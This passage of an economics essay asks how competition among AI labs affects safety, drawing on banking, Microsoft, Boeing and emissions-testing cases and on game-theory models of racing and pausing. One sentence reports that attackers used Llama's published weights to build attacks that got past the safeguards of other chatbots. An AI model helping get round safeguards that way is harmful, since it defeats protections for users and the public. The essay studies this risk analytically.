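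Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) made a cleaner comparison in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. In the nineteenth century, the capital legally required of an American national bank jumped at a threshold, which made entry easier in some markets than in others. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy benefited, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. Federal deposit insurance did not exist yet, so it cannot explain the result.

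*Competition and bank stability* (Goetz, 2018) found the opposite in a later period. As American states gradually opened urban banking markets to newcomers, banks became less likely to fail and had a smaller share of bad loans. One possible explanation is that banks with little competition charge borrowers more, and borrowers with higher payments default more often. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová) gathered 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depend systematically on how researchers define competition and stability.

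The evidence on whether bankers with market power make less effort is also mixed. According to *Enjoying the Quiet Life Under Deregulation?* (2012), American banks with more market power did not waste more on costs, but they missed profits they could have earned.

The favourable banking results support the second row of the table, in which an accident destroys the firm's position. They are less relevant to the third row, because a bank that fails loses its charter, whereas a lab whose model helps somebody attack a hospital may keep nearly all its customers.

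### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

Microsoft was closer to the third row in the late 1990s, since few Windows users could easily move to another system. The company added features quickly while competing with Netscape. Internet Explorer 3, released in 1996, included ActiveX, which let a web page run a program with the same powers over the computer as its user. Early in 1997, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German group of hackers, showed on television that such a program could secretly add a bank transfer to the user's accounting software. Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, later acknowledged in a memo quoted in eWeek's *Gates: Security Over Features* that the company had made its products more compelling by adding features and making them easy to extend.

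By the end of the 1990s, Microsoft had won the browser market. It released no major version between Internet Explorer 6 in August 2001 and Internet Explorer 7 in October 2006, so it did respond to weaker competition by doing less. Its record on security is more mixed. Steve Lipner, who worked on security at Microsoft, told DevX that the company set up its Secure Windows Initiative in early 2000 to train programmers and review code. That was before the worst attacks, although the Melissa virus had already spread through Word and Outlook in 1999.

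In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), a former member of Microsoft's security response team recalls that some product groups resisted the early security work. Outlook long allowed malicious programs sent by email to start automatically, and The Register complained that Microsoft had needed years of "public humiliation" to change this.

Two worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, followed in 2001. In July, Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, a figure Microsoft cites. Nimda appeared in September and spread through email, shared folders and web pages. According to Threatpost's *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*, it was hard to remove and brought Microsoft more and longer support calls. Customers still paid most of the cleanup costs.

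Both worms attacked Microsoft's web server, the software that runs a company's website. Microsoft had not won that market. The free program Apache ran more websites, and a customer could switch to it without giving up Windows on office computers. After the attacks, a senior analyst at the research firm Gartner advised companies to consider alternatives. Within weeks, the Windows division reviewed its security programmes and held calls with important customers, according to Cherry's *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (2001). Employees recall in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms made some customers rethink their use of the server.

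Gates sent his Trustworthy Computing memo to all staff on 15 January 2002. He wrote that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". He also gave a commercial reason. Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) quotes his view that making .NET trustworthy mattered more than any other part of the company's work, because otherwise people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest. Microsoft had already won in operating systems, but .NET was its new platform for internet software, where it had to compete with an established rival, Java.

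The memo began Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, according to Cherry (2002) in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*. Cherry thought this one was more likely to succeed because it came from the top. An eWeek timeline shows that Microsoft took more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training in February and delayed its next server system in March. That system went on sale in April 2003.

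Visible damage explains the timing of this change better than slack does. Microsoft had dominated operating systems for years before it stopped 70 teams at once. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), an analyst at the research firm IDC complains that Microsoft had patched one flaw after another without changing the underlying design, although users had been protesting for quite some time. In 2001 the damage became impossible to ignore, some customers could switch to other products, and the next contest depended on customers' trust. Slack probably helped Microsoft to respond on such a scale, since a weaker company might not have survived a long delay. But slack alone seems to have produced at most the small programme of 2000, and even that may have been a response to earlier viruses.

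The new policy could not remove the old software from customers' computers. In mid-January 2003, Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) quoted a security specialist who called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for Microsoft. Ten days later the Slammer worm spread around the world through a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a database program that Microsoft had released before the memo. A patch had been available for six months, but many customers had not installed it. ActiveX lasted much longer because companies had built their own systems on it, and removing it would have broken them. Internet Explorer still supported ActiveX when Microsoft retired the browser in 2022.

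A dominant AI model could leave a similar legacy on a larger scale. Vipra and Korinek warn that if businesses in many industries build on one model, they all inherit its errors and weaknesses, some of which may stay hidden until the products are in use. A winner with time to spare could retrain its model, but it would also have to persuade or help its customers to replace what they had built on the old one.

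### When slack comes too late

Microsoft could fix most of its mistakes, even if doing so was slow and expensive. But a company cannot undo some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Llama, Meta's language model, to design attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Meta could release a safer model later, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Vipra and Korinek also take seriously the possibility that more capable systems could irreversibly harm society as a whole.

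For irreversible harm, it matters whether the market tips before or after models become dangerous. Suppose the winner of the three-step market becomes perfectly careful as soon as the market tips. Until then, both firms take shortcuts whenever they are level or one step apart. Once models are powerful enough, each shortcut has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster.

| When models become powerful enough | Chance that the market is still open | Chance of disaster from shortcuts taken before the tip |
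|---|---|---|
| At the start of the contest | 100% | 8.2% |
| After three steps | 58% | 3.7% |
| After five steps | 34% | 2.1% |

The winner's later care does not change the last column. If the market tips while models are still fairly harmless, the winner faces less competitive pressure in time to be careful with the dangerous ones. If models become dangerous while rivals are still evenly matched, the temptation to take shortcuts is greatest when they can do permanent damage. Some of the resulting disasters might happen only after the market tips, and even a careful winner may be unable to stop them if others already have the flawed model or its stolen weights.

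## Safety when rivalry does not end

In some markets, no lab ever becomes dominant. A lab releases a better model, earns extra revenue for a few months, and then loses the lead to a rival's next release, so none gets lasting relief from competitive pressure. But competing with the same rivals for years can also give labs a reason for restraint.

### Why the pressure stays level

Suppose two labs each release a new model every six months, three months apart, and whichever has the newer model earns an extra $20 million a month. A lab that spends one more month on testing loses $20 million, because its rival keeps the lead for that month. The delay causes no further loss, because the customers it missed will choose again after the next release. But the lab loses another $20 million each time it adds a month of testing to a release, for as long as both labs stay in business. In a tipping market,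 an extra month of testing would cost far more while the labs were level and very little once one of them had won.

When competitive pressure is constant, a lab has no calm period in which to catch up on safety work. A lab that skips two weeks of testing to meet a release date may intend to make them up afterwards, but the next deadline is soon just as close. If it skips two weeks at every release, it has missed twelve weeks of testing after six releases. Modest shortcuts repeated this way can add up to more than those taken in a short, fierce contest, as the earlier comparison of the two markets showed.

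Standards can also fall while the pressure stays the same. Staff judge how much testing is enough partly by what they did last time. If each release gets 5 per cent less testing than the one before and nothing goes wrong, no single cut looks large, but after ten cuts the lab does only about 60 per cent of the testing it did at the start.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift at NASA the normalisation of deviance. After a space shuttle flight in 1981, engineers found damage to a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Because the shuttle had returned safely, they came to treat such damage as an acceptable risk, and later flights seemed to confirm this. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The pressure on NASA came mostly from its launch schedule rather than from a rival, so the case is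 evidence about drift under repeated deadlines, whatever their source.

### Garages that test exhaust fumes

In New York State, private garages carry out emissions tests, and drivers choose which garage to use. The state limits the price of a test, so garages have little room to compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. This is illegal and the extra pollution harms the public, but it benefits the drivers of those cars.

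Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Some new garages seem to have used leniency to break into the market. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) had found a similar incentive in California, where drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

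This is a clear example of competition in the market. No garage expects to capture the state's whole market, and the pressure has no obvious peak, yet lenient testing is common. Competition and leniency are correlated, but busy areas also differ from quiet ones in other ways, so competition may not be the cause. Still, the finding that strict garages lose more customers where drivers have more alternatives fits well with competition being a cause.

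*Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008), another study of emissions tests, supports the idea that a workplace's habits become its standard. Among inspectors who worked at more than one garage, the same inspector passed more cars at a lenient garage than at a strict one.

The garage example applies best to AI safeguards that annoy paying customers but protect other people. A lab that refuses a doubtful request may lose the user to a lab that accepts it. The example applies less well to dangers to the customers themselves, since drivers are unlikely to look for a garage that will test their own brakes leniently.

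### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus have sold nearly all the world's large airliners since the late 1990s, and neither expects to drive out the other. Even so, Boeing came under acute pressure in 2011. Airbus had announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing jets were to be 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved the model, named the 737 MAX, the following month.

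The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the new model similar to older 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

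*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of a US House of Representatives committee, found that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. The committee also blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information, and a regulator that had delegated much of its work to Boeing employees. Competition was one cause among several. Airbus was under pressure from the same rivalry and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo.

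A stable duopoly can produce such bursts because airlines buy in large lots and keep their aircraft for decades. Training and spare parts make switching expensive, so losing one order can mean losing an airline for a generation. Each big order is therefore a small competition for the market within the duopoly's ongoing rivalry. AI labs whose customers sign long contracts or build their own systems on one model would face similar contests. Boeing's burst was also long, since the MAX reached its first airline almost six years after the board approved it.

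Boeing's market penalty was limited. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost it roughly $20 billion, but most airlines could not switch to Airbus, which had sold its production years ahead. Over a longer period, however, flying became much safer while the two companies competed. Strict certification, public accident investigations and airlines' fear of crashes probably explain more of this than the number of manufacturers. Continuing rivalry is compatible with high safety where outsiders can see failures and penalize the firms for them.

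### Rivals who expect to meet again

A firm that will face the same rival for years has to consider how that rival will respond. Suppose two labs each earn 10 per period when both test fully and 8 when both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 12 and the careful lab earns 6. In a single period, each lab does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does.

Suppose that after each period the labs compete again with probability q. Each lab tests fully until the other cuts corners, and from then on both cut corners. The first lab to cut corners gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period. A lab does at least as well by testing fully if q is at least one half, because the labs can then expect at least one later period on average.

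Restraint also depends on how soon a lab notices its rival's shortcut. If noticing takes n periods, the rival earns the extra 2 in each of them, and restraint is worthwhile only if qⁿ is at least one half. When q is 90 per cent, restraint is still worthwhile with a delay of six periods, but not seven.

The threat of punishment cannot sustain restraint if both labs know which period is the last. Neither can punish the other after that period, so both cut corners in it. Because they will do so regardless of what happened earlier, the threat also fails in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A market that may tip to one firm has no fixed end date, but the rivalry is still expected to be shorter than one between lasting rivals, and cutting corners can end it sooner. If the lab that cut corners wins, its rival may be unable to punish it. This is the strongest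 reason to expect more restraint between lasting rivals than between firms competing for dominance.

The New York garages also competed with each other day after day. But a garage could not easily see how its rivals tested, and with thousands of competitors it had no practical way to punish any one of them. Repeated competition encourages restraint only when firms are few enough, and can see each other's conduct well enough, to respond to each other.

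Rivals with a long relationship can also agree to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. For about five years, the three carmakers had assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

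### How far two firms go before stopping

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask how far two profit-seeking firms would push a dangerous technology if each could watch the other.

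Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. A firm's profit π(x, y) rises with its own technology x and falls with its rival's technology y. While the more advanced firm is still moving, there is a risk λ(x) per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm goes on as long as

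(percentage gain in its profit from going slightly further) > λ(x)

The gain depends on where the rival is, which leads to two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at the starting point, which Fudenberg and Koh compare to a monopolist's choice. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and kept assuming, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects to take customers from a rival that is standing still, but the rival is moving too, so neither gains share.

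When both firms can see each other perfectly, the technology always ends up between the two limits. A firm left alone at the upper limit would stop at once. Each firm knows that if it stops there, the other will stop immediately too, so neither has a reason to go further.

The next table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which two firms divide a prize that grows as technology advances. The last three columns give the technology level at which development stops and, in brackets, the chance of disaster before reaching that level.

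| Share of the prize for a firm one unit ahead | Best stopping point for the two firms jointly | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 (22%) | 1.0 (22%) | 1.0 (22%) |
| 73% | 1.0 (22%) | 1.9 (44%) | 3.5 (78%) |
| 88% | 1.0 (22%) | 1.6 (36%) | 4.7 (94%) |

When a lead brings no extra share, the firms stop where they would have agreed to stop. The upper limit rises with the value of a lead. The lower limit falls again in the last row because a firm far ahead of a rival that isn't advancing already has almost the whole prize. For the middle row, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper limit and run a 78 per cent risk, even though they can observe each other perfectly.

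### Slow news and distrust

Suppose instead that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still moving. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms might still coordinate on stopping. If the delay is short, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

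In Fudenberg and Koh's example, disaster comes after one unit of time on average if nobody stops. Endless racing can sustain itself only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing to the end, so slow detection alone is a weak obstacle to stopping in this example.

Distrust does more harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. A firm can then either stop at an agreed moment and hope that its rival does the same, or keep going until it has confirmation that the rival has stopped. Using the same example, the table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop at all.

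| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Trust needed for stopping together to be possible | Trust needed to make stopping first worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 units | 10.9% | 12.6% |

Below the first threshold, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between the two thresholds, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above the second threshold, two firms that are both willing to stop may still race forever, but this quickly becomes less likely as trust grows. If the odds that the rival is willing to stop are three times the threshold odds, the chance that they race forever is at most one in nine.

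Faster news lowers the second threshold but raises the first. A firm that stops first loses less, because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting for confirmation, so each is tempted to let the other go first. A firm that puts the chance of a willing rival at 8 per cent could stop together with such a rival when news takes four units to arrive, but not when it takes two. When news takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the endless race is no longer certain. Partial transparency can therefore be worse than either very little or a great deal.

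The thresholds are low in this example because disaster is almost certain if nobody stops. The result would be less hopeful if the firms thought disaster was unlikely. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after development stops, as it might if an existing model could cause the disaster. A high but constant risk then does not restrain the firms, because stopping no longer removes it. Only the prospect that the risk will grow restrains them, and firms that already face a severe risk may race further because they have less to lose.

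Permanent stopping is the least realistic assumption, since a lab that pauses can start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit no longer holds if firms can resume. The threat to resume could keep a race going past that limit, but it could also lead both firms to stop much earlier.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) address this possibility in their second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, which is below full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only if the better of the two firms' models is above the threshold.

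The firms can race, which means moving at full speed whatever happens, or pace, which means moving in step with the threshold once they are level. When one firm is ahead in the pacing pattern, it usually slows down and gives up its lead while the follower runs at full speed to catch up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by slowing down, so it keeps racing.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Racing together makes each firm's profit grow faster than pacing together, by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that falls back while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. The outcome depends on how the risk of racing compares with these two amounts:

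- **Low risk, below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not, because both firms earn more by racing even after allowing for disaster.
- **Intermediate risk.** Both patterns are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but a firm whose rival is certain to race does best to race too.
- **High risk, above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

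In one of their examples of intermediate risk, the firm slightly ahead gets 0.345 times its current profit rate by racing. If it slows down, it gets about 0.370 if its rival also slows after catching up, but 0.340 if the rival races throughout. In this example, then, the leader gains from slowing down only if its rival later slows too. This is in line with Gan's finding that one lab slowing down alone achieves little.

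The threat of a future race can keep both firms restrained. Both keep pace with the threshold, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. Where the risk is intermediate, the threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The threat needs no contract or court to enforce it, but it makes the arrangement fragile, since one false alarm would start the race that both firms wanted to avoid.

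Faster safety research supports restraint because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing and raises the speed at which they can advance safely. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant risk of 0.4 per unit of time above the threshold, racing is the only possible outcome if safety advances at half of full speed, but it is ruled out if safety advances at nine tenths of full speed.

### What rivals cannot see

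So far each firm in the second model knows exactly how capable its rival is. Real labs use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may learn about them only months later. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm can now speed up in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has built a lead the rival cannot close.

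The table gives the longest lag at which restraint can still be sustained, calculated from their formulas for a constant risk above the threshold. The calculation assumes that safety advances at half of full speed and that future profits are discounted as in their examples. A firm that races while its rival stands still multiplies its profit about sevenfold in one unit of time.

| Risk per unit of time above the threshold | Longest lag that restraint survives |
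|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Restraint fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units |
| 0.7 | 0.20 units |
| 0.8 | 0.35 units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units |
| 1.0 or more | Restraint survives any lag |

If a unit of time were two years, restraint would survive about two months of hidden progress at a risk of 0.6 and about eight months at a risk of 0.8. Hidden progress also makes racing an equilibrium at every level of risk, even the highest. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work and report on it.

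This view of transparency is more favourable than the one in *Racing to Ruin* because no lab in the second model suspects that its rival is incapable of restraint. Learning sooner what a rival has done therefore only makes cheating less attractive. If labs do have that suspicion, they may need some other reason to trust each other as well as better monitoring.

In both models, firms choose how fast to go but not whether to run another safety test. In the second model, safety research advances by itself, but real labs pay for much of it and can cut it when they are in a hurry. A race could therefore slow the safety threshold's advance as well as outrun it, which would make restraint harder to restore. Both models also have only two firms, which care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to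 society.

### The dispute over slowing down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei saw a legal problem in antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce or how good to make it. An agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like an agreement to produce less. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them without taking part, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait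 for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would make subscriptions worth less. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies should not control AI safety. Fortune reports that the subscribers do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. President Donald Trump, however, rejected the calls for regulation.

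The European diesel case shows why courts distrust private agreements on quality. Those carmakers had also agreed to hold back a technology, and this harmed the public. But they held back technology for cleaning exhaust, whereas the AI companies proposed to slow down the technology that creates the danger. A narrow waiver would have to allow the second kind of agreement without allowing the first, for example by covering the exchange of test results while excluding prices and product plans.

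In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, labs can show restraint without an agreement if they expect their rivals to respond. American courts do not treat parallel conduct as illegal by itself, so a lab can legally slow down in the hope that others will follow. But at intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and firms that are not allowed to talk to each other have trouble settling on the better one. They can try to do so through public essays and replies, but the subscribers' lawyers present these as evidence of a deal.

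### The White House Accord

Agreeing on a common safety standard is less ambitious than agreeing to develop AI at the same pace. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

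The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what they then promised:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
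| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting at which an independent committee of the board checks compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

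Shared deadlines can ease competitive pressure a little. If all six companies have to pay for an auditor by the same day, none falls behind the others by doing so. But the promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes. The deadlines also don't limit the pace of development, so a company can meet every one and still release its next model as early as it likes. All six signatories are American, so they may still fear losing ground to foreign labs.

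Audits could shorten the lag that makes restraint fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if rivals or the public learn what the auditors find. The five promises cover hiring an auditor but not publishing the results.

Each company also hires its own auditor, much as New York drivers choose which garage tests their cars, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business to one who is not. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

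## Whether the market for frontier AI is tipping

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. Labs rent these models to developers, who build them into other software, and offer the public assistants such as ChatGPT. More recently, labs have begun selling personal agents, which act for a user through that person's email, calendar and payment accounts. They also use their best models for their own AI research. By late 2026 no lab clearly dominated any of these four areas, but some of these markets could tip much more easily than others.

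Expert opinion on whether the market is tipping has already changed once. When Vipra and Korinek first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. The revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), counts 16 labs that had since produced a better model than the original GPT-4. OpenAI's best model then led Google's by 37 points on the Elo scale, which means that users comparing answers from the two would have preferred OpenAI's about 55 per cent of the time.

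OpenAI has since lost its lead in revenue too. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion in October (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026), but it would be about $70 billion if OpenAI, like Anthropic, included the full value of sales through partners.

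OpenAI's early lead was not decisive, but Anthropic's might be, since a market starting to tip towards Anthropic would at first look much like the current one.

### Four possible feedback loops

A lab with more users collects more conversations to train on, which could improve its model and bring in more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop matters but that user data is not the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such a loop can even favour the lab that is behind if extra data soon stops helping. In that case, a small lab may learn much more from a million new conversations than a lab that already has a billion.

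The best evidence on whether having more chat users leads to better models is indirect. In February 2025 ChatGPT received 76.5 per cent of visits to the websites of seven leading assistants and Claude received 1.4 per cent, according to Similarweb estimates in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Yet in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. About a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI's much larger share of visits did not put its models clearly ahead, so chat data cannot create a strong feedback loop by itself. Records of agents working through long programming tasks may be more useful for training, and Anthropic has many business customers who could supply them.

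A lab with better models can use them to build the next ones sooner, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. In 2024 they cited Google, where AI produced more than a quarter of new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

This loop tips the market only if the leader gains more from it than followers gain by copying. Suppose a lab is three months ahead, and its better model lets it work 10 per cent faster than its rival. Over a year, its lead would grow by about 1.2 months. But if the rival saved two months a year by studying the leader's products and published results, the lead would shrink.

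The public scores show no widening gap. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, also gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 174. But he notes that insiders at both companies fear what their unreleased models can do, and outsiders can't compare those models. If a lab kept its best model for its own use, rivals would also have less to copy, so the loop could be strongest where outsiders have the least information.

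An assistant that stores years of a user's projects is hard to replace, and so is an agent with access to the user's bank and calendar. This lock-in would become part of a feedback loop if shops and software makers began adapting their services to the agent with the most users, as game developers once did with the PlayStation.

There is little evidence yet on how strong this effect is. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that the share of new claude.ai users still using it after six months rose from 25 to 45 per cent. Stored memory may have contributed, but so may better models. In the policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, OECD economists expect security worries to grow as agents reach deeper into companies' computer systems. That could raise switching costs and help large firms that can bundle AI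 with security products.

Google can offer Gemini through its existing products, such as Android phones, its search app and its office software. Gemini's share of website visits rose from 5.6 per cent in February 2025 to 28.6 per cent in June 2026, then fell for four months in a row to 24.7 per cent. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows and Office. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that in a February 2026 survey, 17 per cent of American adults said they ever used Copilot, compared with 44 per cent for ChatGPT, which had no such distribution channel. Existing products seem better at getting people to try an assistant than at making it their favourite.

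The OECD is more concerned about firms that own several layers of the industry. Three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud computing market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics chips. A cloud provider that also sells AI models could charge rival labs more for computing power or give its own models better terms. The market for models could then become concentrated even if none of the four loops were strong.

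### What keeps the market open

Many customers use several models, though most of them rely heavily on one. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of unusually tech-savvy people who use chat assistants, 82.4 per cent used at least two and 52.9 per cent at least three. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined firms' actual usage. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mostly experimenting. In more recent data from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8 per cent of applications on one large marketplace used two or more models.

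In one year, only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model provider, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a provider they already had, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026). Yet between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12 to 40 per cent, and OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent.

The two findings are consistent because spending was growing so fast. A company that spends $1 million with OpenAI and then adds $2 million with Anthropic has not left OpenAI, but OpenAI's share of its budget has fallen from 100 to 33 per cent. Loyal customers do little to protect a lead while most of next year's spending is not yet committed to any provider. They will protect it better once growth slows, so the market may be less open in 2030 than the shifts in share since 2023 suggest.

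Switching is easiest for developers, who reach a model through a programming interface, a standard way for programs to send each other requests. OpenRouter, the marketplace that Demirer and colleagues studied, offers hundreds of models through a single interface, so a developer can often change models by editing a line of code and rerunning some tests. In 2025 the top model on OpenRouter usually kept its lead for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point.

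Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, limit what a winner could charge. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90 per cent less in 2025 than closed models with the same benchmark performance, but they never handled more than 30 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter. Price seemed to matter little. *State of AI* (2026), another study of the same marketplace, found that across models, a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

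That changed within a year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American labs carried only 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, compared with roughly 80 per cent for all closed models in mid-2025. Their use still grew in absolute terms. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to shop around, and its traffic figures count a cheap translation the same as an expensive piece of programming. The figures are therefore better evidence of how fast customers can move than of where the profit goes.

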